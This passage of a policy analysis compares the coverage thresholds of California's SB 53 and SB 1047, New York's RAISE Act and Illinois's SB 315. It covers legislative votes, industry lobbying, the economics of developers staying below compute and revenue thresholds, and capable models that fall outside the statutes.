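Repealing the clause freed some companies from the law. A company that spent $30 million on each of four distilled models would have been a large developer because its spending totaled $120 million. At the 2024 price, each of those models would take about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, so the amended law covers neither the models nor the company. But the clause would have applied most often to companies that were already large developers, because many of them sell small models distilled from their biggest ones.

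The state's new office could perhaps restore part of this by rule. It may consider extra reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and could ask large frontier developers which models they have distilled. However, the law applies only to frontier models, so a developer could argue that the office has no power to regulate a smaller model.

### Three developers under both texts

The effect of the amendments depends a lot on the company. The three examples below are hypothetical and use the 2024 price of compute.

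For example, a new lab with no revenue might raise $1 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $210 million. Under the June text, it would have been a large developer with every duty in the bill. It would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep detailed records of its tests, and withhold the model if releasing it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it would have only the lower tier's duties, so it would need no safety framework and face no fines under the act. The full duties would begin only in the January after its annual revenue passed $500 million, when many people may already be using the model.

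A hypothetical retailer with $40 billion in revenue spends $8 million distilling another company's frontier model for its own shopping assistant. Under the June text, the assistant counted as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar enough to the original model's, but the retailer had no duties because it had not spent the required $100 million. It also has no duties under the amended law. Its revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, but the training took only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold.

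For example, an established developer might have $10 billion in revenue, a flagship model that cost $350 million to train, and a smaller model distilled from it for $12 million. The developer is a large developer under the June text and in the upper tier under the amended law. The flagship took 5 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model under both. The smaller model took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations and is a frontier model only under the June text. Under the amended law, the developer can release the smaller model in New York without covering it in a safety framework or publishing a transparency report about it.

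The amendments most benefit companies that build a powerful model before they have customers. Lawmakers had chosen to measure spending in order to cover such companies, but a revenue test postpones their main duties until they earn enough. The lower tier may still have no companies in it, so the loss of coverage is mostly in the future.

### Where the amendments widened coverage

The amended law imposes some duties on developers the June text did not cover at all. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reflected this change when it reported that the agreed law would require incident reports "for both big and small models". The phrase is misleading, because the law covers only models that exceed 10^26 operations.

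These are developers that spend $100 million or less on a model above the compute threshold, the same group that SB 1047's cost test excluded. The June bill did not cover a lab that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $77 million. That lab is now in the lower tier, or in the upper tier if its group has enough revenue. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, $100 million will buy about 5.7 × 10^26 operations by 2029, and the June bill would not have covered any model trained with less compute than that. Removing the spending test could eventually bring more models under the law than repealing the distillation clause removed.

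Coverage also begins sooner. The June text applied to a person that "has trained" a frontier model, while the amended law also covers a person that has only started training one. An upper-tier company must therefore have a safety framework during its first frontier training run. The change matters less for a lower-tier company, because its transparency report is not due until release.

The June text did not specify whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted toward the compute threshold, but Cooley notes that the amended law expressly includes them.

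Out-of-state universities lost their exemption. The June bill exempted academic research at any accredited college or university, but the final law exempts only those in New York, along with Empire AI, a public-private research partnership in the state. A university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model and made it available to New Yorkers would be covered. Few universities could afford to train one, so the change may never affect anyone, but it could still matter in court. MultiState suggests that the clause limiting the act to models with a connection to New York could help defend it under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine restricting state laws that burden or discriminate against interstate commerce. An exemption reserved for New York's own universities may weaken that defence.

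The amendments also expanded some duties. The June bill banned only false or misleading statements that a developer knowingly made in or about its required documents. The amended law bans any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable. This covers a chief executive's remarks in an interview as well as filings. Transparency reports are new, as Cooley notes, and so are registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use. An established developer has more paperwork under the amended law than under the June bill, but the state can no longer penalise it for releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

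## What narrow scope gained politically

The political argument for a narrow law is that it provokes little opposition. Start-ups, universities and businesses that only use AI have no reason to fight a law that exempts them, and the few companies it covers can afford to comply. On this account, SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed largely because its heaviest duties fell on fewer developers.

The political effect of narrow scope is hard to test because California and New York narrowed coverage and cut developers' duties at the same time. Illinois's law is the most useful comparison because it adopted the same thresholds in 2026 but added a heavier duty.

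### Votes on SB 1047 and SB 53

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote, in May | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote on the final text | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate vote on the final text | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed | Signed |

The SB 53 figures come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) confirms the Assembly vote. Slightly different early counts still circulate. CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15 for SB 1047, and a California Legislature floor analysis (2025) gives a provisional 45–7 for SB 53.

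SB 53 did better in the Assembly, where four of the 20 Republicans voted for it, seven voted against and nine did not vote. But the final Senate votes on the two bills were almost the same. An election between the two bills had also changed the membership of both houses, so the text may not explain the whole shift in the Assembly.

Both California bills comfortably exceeded the 41 votes needed in the Assembly and the 21 needed in the Senate, but Governor Newsom vetoed the broader one. New York's legislators also passed a broader text, but Governor Hochul insisted on California's definitions. If narrow scope was decisive, it was probably decisive with the two governors.

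The first Senate votes are a poor guide to how many senators opposed the final bills. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows only one senator against SB 1047 in May 2024, three months before nine opposed the final text. All ten Republican senators voted for SB 53 when the Senate first voted on it. That version contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but no transparency duties. Eight senators opposed the final version, which suggests that the added duties mattered to some of them.

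The Assembly's privacy committee voted on SB 53 both before and after the September narrowing. In July 2025, it voted 10–0, with five members not voting, to approve the version with a $100 million revenue threshold and independent audits. In September, it voted 12–1, with two not voting, to approve the version with a $500 million threshold and no audits. The narrowing had little visible effect on the committee, but no member had voted against the July version, so there was no opposition there to remove.

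### Supporters and opponents in California

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Anthropic asked for changes and gave the amended bill tentative support in a letter to Newsom, as Rogelberg recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Supporters included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio said society could not let AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

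Opposition from start-ups complicates the argument that narrow scope reduces political resistance, because SB 1047's $100 million cost test already exempted nearly all of them, and the bill did not regulate businesses that only used AI. Many start-ups objected because they built products on open-weight models and feared that Meta and others would stop releasing them, a worry that exempting start-ups from the law's duties does not remove.

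A revenue threshold may still have helped, because it is easier to explain than a test based on future training costs. A founder can see at once that a company with no sales is far below $500 million.

By September 2025, the opposition had changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including labour unions, children's groups, AI safety organizations, Anthropic and a few small AI companies such as Elicit. Five organizations opposed the bill outright and four opposed it unless amended; all nine were business or trade groups. The AI safety movement still supported the narrowed bill, even though it no longer required the outside audits that many in the movement wanted.

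The University of California also supported SB 53. It had an obvious reason to, because the bill proposed to place the public computing cluster there if possible. An exemption cannot explain its support, since the bill has none for academic research.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are on neither list. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Meta described SB 53 as a step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that some provisions took account of start-ups but warned that the law could squeeze them out.

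Large developers also work through trade associations, so a company absent from the list was not necessarily neutral. Google and Meta, for example, belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it.

That association wrote a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology group. The three groups welcomed the September changes but objected to the bill's focus on large developers, so narrowing the scope had given them a new complaint. They had also opposed SB 1047, which had no revenue test, so covering small developers again would probably not have ended their opposition.

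Most of the letter was about duties. The associations wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, at least 60 days to correct violations, and no special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. A higher revenue threshold would not have met any of these demands.

The lists may be slightly out of date. The amended text had been in print for less than a week, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

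### Lighter duties at the same time

The committee's staff listed 13 changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. Only three were clearly about coverage: the higher revenue threshold, the exclusion of models below the compute threshold, and the removal of the Attorney General's power to redefine the scope.

A fourth change required safety frameworks only from the upper tier, which affected both coverage and duties. Nearly all the other changes reduced duties or penalties, for example by removing audits and limiting which incidents developers had to report. One barred local governments from regulating frontier models, which companies would welcome regardless of how many of them the law covered.

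Penalties are an especially large difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Google would have been in the upper tier wherever the legislature set the revenue threshold, so the lighter penalties and duties mattered much more to them than the threshold did.

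Anthropic's support is the best-documented change of position, and its letter cites both the bill's requirements and its scope. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also approved of exempting smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. But compliance was easy for Anthropic mainly because it already did most of what the bill required. It had published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and it wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed.

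The letter also mentions a commercial benefit. If every large developer must disclose its safety work, none can gain an advantage by cutting back on it. This gives covered companies a positive reason to support the law, which the usual argument about affordability leaves out. The benefit depends on covering all the serious competitors, so a company in Anthropic's position would not want the scope to be too narrow.

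### Alignment between New York and California

The December 2025 deal, which brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, may also explain industry reactions in New York. On the day Hochul signed the act, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) called this alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Its statement does not mention the revenue threshold or the exemption for small developers.

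OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the final deal, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Both companies said it was good for two large states to have similar laws, though OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that a single federal standard would still be better. Anthropic had been less supportive of the text passed in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark said that some definitions were too broad and that the large fines could endanger smaller companies.

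These companies gained one set of definitions to follow in both states. The narrower scope did not exempt them from anything, since they were covered both before and after the deal. Two matching broad laws would have given them the same benefit, but California had already enacted a narrow one, so in practice New York could align with it only by narrowing its own bill.

Clark's concern for smaller companies fits the original political argument better. But that concern was about fines as well as coverage, and the deal cut the maximum fines by 90%.

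### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the scope of all three as very similar.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The revenue threshold applies to the developer, although the Daily Herald describes it as applying to models that generate more than $500 million.

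The main difference is that Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general.

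Illinois's SB 315 won broad support even though it added audits, which suggests that a bill does not need lighter duties to gain political support. The House passed it 110–0 on 27 May 2026, five days after the Senate passed it 52–5, according to AnIntent (2026), a blog citing NBC News. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for it. Neither California bill had nearly as much support in the votes on its final text.

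The high revenue threshold may have made the audits easier to accept. If an audit costs $1 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 20% from a start-up that earns $5 million. Under SB 315, only the larger company would have to pay. A narrow law can therefore impose a costly duty without giving start-ups much reason to object, so California's legislators may not have needed to remove audits when they raised the threshold.

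The large majorities may have other explanations. None of the leading AI developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so fewer jobs there depend on them. These developers already had to prepare safety frameworks for California and New York, so the audit was the main new cost. Alarm over that summer's attacks by AI agents cannot explain the result, because legislators voted before the public knew about them. The votes also reflect only what lawmakers wanted, which may differ from what the companies paying for the audits wanted.

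Narrow scope also made the law easier to defend publicly. When Pritzker signed it, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. That argument suits a law that covers a few very large companies, but it would be a strange defense of one that also applied to local shops and university laboratories.

By July 2026, three states had enacted essentially the same thresholds. A legislature that copies them does not have to debate again which companies to cover, and can concentrate on what those companies should do. California may be moving in the same direction, since Newsom's November 2026 recommendations include independent testing.

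### The campaign against Alex Bores

The campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, continued after New York narrowed the act. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and his main opponent in the technology industry was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

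Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores. It called the version of the RAISE Act legislators passed in June an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". The campaign continued after Hochul's December deal, until the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. By then, the group had spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

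Groups that favoured stronger AI regulation, including one backed by Anthropic, spent more than twice as much, about $19 million, to support Alex Bores. He still lost to fellow Democrat Micah Lasher, 39.1% to 35.0%, in the Associated Press count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

The campaign is good evidence that narrow scope does not satisfy every opponent. Leading the Future objected to states making their own AI rules, and that objection applies even to a law that covers only five companies. Bores had also fought for the broader version, so the group had reason to oppose him whatever Hochul signed. OpenAI welcomed the final act while its president helped fund the campaign against the sponsor, so a company's official endorsement may reveal little about the wider industry's intentions.

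The result is much weaker evidence about what voters thought of the law. Lasher was the favourite, and a group backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. After winning, he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Nationally, AI also ranked only 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He thought Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. His organization opposed SB 53, so he knows the industry's side well but is not neutral. Bores made a similar point, complaining that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026).

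It did not deter lawmakers in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315, which mandates audits, with no votes against less than four weeks before the primary.

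## How clear the thresholds are and whether developers can stay under them

The laws' narrow scope was popular partly because most companies could see immediately that they were not covered. A law is legible in this sense if a company, regulator or outsider can easily tell in advance whether it applies. For example, a supermarket chain that has never trained a model can tell without a lawyer that SB 53 does not cover it.

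A clear threshold also has a drawback, which is that developers know how much compute they can use without crossing it. If a law's main duties begin above 10^26 operations, a run of 9.9 × 10^25 is free of those duties.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. The legislature decides what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to create. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what they require and a court later has to apply them to past conduct. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

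The two thresholds are rules, and the states created them with unusually little effort, mostly by borrowing the numbers. Neither state had to work out from scratch how large a model must be before it becomes dangerous, but that work normally makes a rule fit its purpose.

A clear rule mainly benefits companies that the laws do not cover. With only about five developers in the upper tier, officials could examine each one individually under a looser test, such as whether its models pose a serious risk to the public. But thousands of other companies would then be unsure whether the laws might apply to them too.

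The compute threshold is less clear than it looks. The number is fixed, but the statutes leave open how to count some operations, such as those that generate synthetic data. Unless officials issue guidance first, a court would settle such questions after the developer had finished training. Kaplow's distinction between how complex a law is and when its content is decided helps to explain the problem. For a company near the threshold, the compute test works partly like a standard, because some of its content may be decided only after the company has acted.

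A standard such as "unreasonable risk" is harder to plan around than a numerical threshold because it has no exact line for a developer to stay just under. But a developer knows its own safety costs much better than the state does, so it can exaggerate them when arguing about how much care is reasonable.

The laws use rules to decide who is covered but leave most of the safety measures to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends similar flexibility for safety measures. It proposes starting mostly with high-level principles, because the risks are poorly understood and specific rules go out of date or encourage box-ticking, then adding more rules over time. This assumes that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which the revenue test makes more likely for the upper tier. But the paper also recommends that regulators and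 third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles. California has no audit requirement and New York's new office is small, so the states have adopted the flexibility more fully than the oversight.

### What different thresholds require people to know

The table compares the two current tests with two alternatives. It adapts the criteria that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out for Newsom's working group in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

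| Quantity | When the figure is available | Who has the data | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before training; as a total afterwards | The developer and whoever runs the data centre | Data-centre operators can; the public can only estimate |
| Group revenue | After the calendar year ends | The developer, its affiliates and their accountants | Usually, if the group is publicly traded; often not if it is private |
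| Training cost | As an estimate before training; as a total afterwards | The developer and its suppliers | Only by estimating both compute and its price |
| Capability test score | Once there is a model to test | The developer and any outside testers | Yes, with access to the model and an agreed test |

The strongest advantage of a compute threshold is timing. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can verify how much computing a customer used without learning the customer's technical secrets. This safeguard is much weaker when a developer trains its models in its own data centre, because no independent supplier has the records. Neither the lower tier's transparency report nor New York's registration statement has to include a compute total, so a regulator would have to ask for it.

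Revenue is the easiest of the four to verify for a publicly traded group, which publishes audited accounts. It is less useful for planning, because a lab that starts training a model in early 2027 for release in 2028 cannot yet know which tier it will be in then.

Training cost depends on both compute and prices, and both are uncertain. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model reaches the $100 million floor in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the correct market price were 30% higher, it would reach the floor at 1.1 × 10^26, and if 30% lower, at 2 × 10^26. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on the number of operations and still disagree about whether the law applied. Dropping the cost test made both states' laws clearer, whatever its effect on coverage.

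Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to confirm a developer's classification of its model by repeating a risk test, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. The main weakness of capability tests is timing. Heim and Koessler think capabilities track risk better than compute does but are much harder to measure. They would therefore use compute as a first filter, much as the working group suggested, and test results to help determine which safeguards a developer needs.

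The choice of metric also determines whether avoiding a threshold does any harm. If a law covered only models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer could avoid it by removing that ability, which is what the legislature would want. Avoiding a revenue threshold has no such benefit, because earning less does not make a developer's models safer.

Compute falls in between. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent meaningfully, because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. The argument is sound for a given model design and training algorithm, which is how they state it. But a developer that also improves its methods may give up very little capability.

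### When a smaller model would pay

Some observers worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* They fear that companies will keep their models just below 10^26 operations or arrange their businesses to stay below $500 million in revenue.

Crossing 10^26 operations adds the most obligations for a technology group whose revenue would put it straight into the upper tier. Such a group is therefore the most likely to have a reason to stop just short of that threshold.

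Whether stopping short would pay depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose the group needs ten more employees at $400,000 each, pays $1.5 million a year for lawyers and outside evaluators, and owes another $1.5 million as its share of the New York regulator's budget. Compliance would then cost $7 million a year. These figures are assumptions, and the extra cost would be much lower for a company that already publishes a safety framework voluntarily.

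The other side of the calculation is the profit the group would lose by training a smaller model. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same amount to what the model earns, and that without the law the group would choose the most profitable size. Let *r* be that size divided by the threshold, and *P* the price of 10^26 operations. At the most profitable size, the last dollar spent on compute earns back exactly one dollar, which fixes how much each doubling is worth. The profit lost by cutting the run back to the threshold is then:

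lost profit = *P* × (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. With *P* at the 2024 price of $70 million, the formula gives these results:

| Most profitable training run | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 | Cheaper than $7 million of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $0.3 million | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $1.3 million | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $7.6 million | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | $27 million | No |
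| 5 × 10^26 | $283 million | No |

The losses from stopping at the threshold start small, because the last few operations in a training run add almost as much to its cost as to its earnings, but they rise quickly. On these assumptions, stopping pays only if the group would otherwise have trained a model up to about 1.5 times the threshold. A developer that wanted a model the size of Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, would lose about 40 times what it saved.

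Avoidance would become more attractive if computing got cheaper, because less money would be at stake in each training run while the paperwork would cost the same. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $35 million, the break-even point would rise from about 1.5 to 1.7 times the threshold. Avoidance would also be more attractive if the group expected one frontier model to commit it to several years of duties. Five years would cost $35 million, and if the group planned only one such model, the break-even point at the 2024 price would be about 2.2 times the threshold.

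A start-up in the lower tier has much less to gain by staying under the threshold. If its transparency report and incident procedures cost $100,000 a year, stopping at the threshold would be worthwhile only if it had planned to exceed it by about 5% or less. The two-tier structure therefore removes most of the jump in compliance costs for small companies, but it also requires very little of them.

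The formula is only a rough guide, because nobody outside the companies knows how profit changes with compute. It also leaves out the value of being first with a better model, which would make staying below the threshold even less attractive. Brookings suggests that customers, investors and buyers may come to expect the kind of risk assessments the law requires. A company that stayed below the threshold might then have to do much of the same work anyway.

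### Penalties compared with compliance

A covered developer could also train the large model and ignore the law. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, a seventh of the assumed annual cost of compliance. If a single $1 million fine were the only consequence of crossing the threshold, only developers planning to exceed it by less than about 17% would shrink their training runs to avoid the fine.

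Openly ignoring the law would risk much more than one fine. In a year, an upper-tier developer might fail to publish a framework and a transparency report and fail to send four quarterly summaries. If courts counted each of the six missing documents as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $6 million in California and $16 million in New York, where the cap rises to $3 million after the first violation. The combined $22 million is about three times the assumed cost of compliance.

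These maximum penalties matter only if the states detect violations. A developer that expected a 20% chance of paying the full $22 million would face an expected penalty of $4.4 million, less than it would spend on compliance. A well-known lab that announced a huge new model could hardly claim to be exempt. Detection would be harder if a large company trained a model for its own use, because the training might attract little attention and outsiders would have difficulty checking how much compute it used. The company would still have to worry about its reputation and about employees reporting it.

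The working group had warned about letting companies classify themselves. If a company publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

### Staying below $500 million

A lower-tier developer could limit its sales to avoid the upper tier. If it keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, giving up $14 million in sales costs it $7 million. Limiting sales would therefore pay only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and about $514 million.

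A fast-growing lab may never have a year with revenue in that range, for example if its revenue triples from $200 million to $600 million from one year to the next. Postponing sales until January costs less than losing them, but the postponed revenue counts in the new year and makes it harder to stay below the threshold again.

Under a 1992 U.S. securities rule, a small company that qualified for lighter disclosure lost that treatment only after its revenue or the value of its publicly held shares had exceeded $25 million for two consecutive years, according to a 2022 draft study of such thresholds by Ewens and colleagues. A similar rule for AI developers would keep one unusual year from moving a developer between tiers. It would also let a lab with rapidly growing revenue stay under the lower tier's duties for another year, and that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit while models are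 improving this quickly.

### French firms with 49 employees

Researchers can detect avoidance at other thresholds by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of companies just below the line. France is a well-known case because many of its labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. A firm that size must, for example, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts.

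Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In France, it bulges from about 46 employees, peaks at 49 and drops sharply at 50. Firms just below 50 were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of those with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47.

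The researchers then built a model of how firms choose their size and used it to estimate what cost would produce this pattern. Their main estimate was that the laws act like a 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the threshold. The result depends on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, and other plausible assumptions about this rate gave estimates between 0.7% and 5.9%.

Crossing the 50-employee line cost firms little. The main estimate is about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700, because an estimated saving in fixed costs offsets most of the tax. Many firms still stayed below the line, probably because not hiring one more person is a cheap and precise way to avoid the laws. An AI developer can also control the length of a training run precisely, so fairly small costs could lead it to stay below 10^26 operations if it already wanted a model close to that threshold.

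French firms just below the threshold also made up for the workers they did not hire by increasing annual hours per worker by about 3.6% and investing more per worker. These firms were unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown. By analogy, a developer that limited its training compute could spend more on better data or on computing power for running the model, neither of which the statutes count.

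Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reporting explained much of the bunching. Workers are hard to hide, and in 2009 France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Training compute is easier to hide, and New York has far fewer people to look for it.

### American companies with limited public float

A company's public float is the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) studied three public float thresholds at which American companies face more disclosure or stricter governance rules. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the thresholds were $25 million from 1992 to 2008, $75 million from 2002, and $700 million for newly public companies from 2012. Above $75 million, for example, a company had to hire an outside auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls.

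The researchers used companies' annual filings from 1994 to 2018 to compare the distribution of floats when each rule was in force with the distribution when it was not. Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules applied. They did not bunch there before a rule began or after it ended, or at other values the researchers chose as a check. This makes it much more likely that the rules caused the bunching.

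Companies near the line reduced their float mainly by borrowing money instead of issuing shares, without changing their operations. Too much debt is costly, so a company far above the threshold would lose more by getting below it than it would save. The researchers looked for the company that would be indifferent between complying and getting below the threshold, and used its cost of avoidance to estimate the cost of the rules. The same reasoning applies to the developer choosing between a smaller model and compliance.

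In the published version, Ewens and colleagues estimated the cost of the three rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median public company, the total was 4.3%, ranging from 2.1% to 6.3% under different assumptions. The estimates include both audit bills and hidden costs, such as the harm from disclosing information that helps competitors.

These percentages offer a rough check on the $7 million assumed for AI developers. A lab with $500 million in revenue might be worth $5 billion. Costs of 1.2% to 1.8% of that value would be $60 million to $90 million in total, or $6 million to $9 million a year at a 10% annual return. The match is partly luck, because the rules are very different. Many costs of securities rules are also fixed, so they should be a smaller percentage of value for a $5 billion company than for the companies in the study.

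The bunching at $75 million seems to have been modest, and strongest in the first years after the rule began. Michael Ewens expects companies that want to grow to avoid the threshold only temporarily. "You're going to cross that threshold eventually," he told Columbia Business School. The same is probably true of AI labs that aim to compete at the frontier, but less obviously true of a large company for which a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is good enough.

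### What the statutes close off and leave open

The affiliate rule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act counts the whole group's revenue, which guards against a form of avoidance that probably occurred in France. A French business could stay below 50 employees by splitting into smaller companies, though it then had to keep separate accounts and lost some control. Garicano and colleagues found a clear drop in the number of firms at 50 employees even among those that belonged to no group, so splitting cannot explain all the bunching. But the drop was smaller when they added up the employees of each corporate group, which suggests that some groups had restructured.

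The statutes don't define "control," but their definition of an affiliate is nearly the same as the one in the federal securities rule quoted in the 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues. Lawyers have used the federal definition for decades, and a court could draw on it.

Because compute is counted cumulatively, a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages, renaming the model, or releasing it as an update.

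Neither provision applies to a developer that actually stays below the threshold. It can do so by training a smaller model, using better methods, or using knowledge distillation, which New York stopped covering when it repealed its distillation clause. It also remains unclear how the thresholds apply to training projects shared between related companies. The harder a developer has to work to use one of these gaps, the less likely it is to do so just to save $7 million a year.

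Developers also have ordinary business reasons for most of these choices. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and distillation is a standard way to make them. A legislature that treated every efficient model as an attempt at evasion would have to regulate much of the industry, which a narrow law is supposed to avoid.

### Evidence of avoidance by AI developers

There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model below 10^26 operations, or its revenue below $500 million, to avoid either law. Brookings reports concern about a regulatory cliff but names no company that has done this.

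This is weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the thresholds. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. A developer may have planned its 2026 models before either law was final, so any effect on training budgets could take longer to appear. Columbia Business School notes that the bunching method does not work for new regulations, even with thousands of companies to compare. Far too few developers can train a frontier model for a cluster below the threshold to be strong evidence of avoidance.

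Most of the data needed to check whether a model crosses the threshold is secret, and Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to show which side a model is on when it is close. New York's planned public list will not show which developers have stayed below the threshold either.

Even an exact compute total would not show why a developer stayed under the threshold. OpenAI, which is covered regardless, probably cut training compute for GPT-5 for ordinary business reasons. If a company not yet covered made the same choice and ended up at 9 × 10^25 operations, it would look just like one that was avoiding the law. Proving avoidance would probably require internal documents or an employee willing to talk.

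## Capable models below the thresholds and proposals to reach them

Some developers may deliberately keep a model under 10^26 operations, but many capable models fall below that threshold because their developers use efficient methods, train them using someone else's larger model, or work on a narrow scientific problem. A rule is underinclusive when it fails to cover cases that pose the risk it is meant to address. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are underinclusive in four ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

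### Efficient models

In their report for Newsom's working group, Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. At least three of them used a small fraction of the 10^26 operations that the thresholds require. Alibaba built QwQ-32B on a base model with about 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, comes to about 6.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, whose pre-training took about 3 × 10^24.

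The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, although the bill's definition excludes it. The experts and the committee's staff used "frontier" to mean the most capable models, while the statute uses it to mean those trained with the most compute. The two groups overlap a lot, but a highly capable model from an efficient developer can fall outside the statute's definition.

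### Distilled models

Many distilled models are also efficient, but much of their ability comes from a larger model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its larger R1 model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, fine-tuning a 32.5-billion-parameter model took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly one sixty-thousandth of the compute threshold.

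A distillation step that small would fall below any plausible compute threshold. A law can cover the student model only by counting the compute used to train its base model or its teacher, or through a separate clause like the one New York repealed.

### Specialised models

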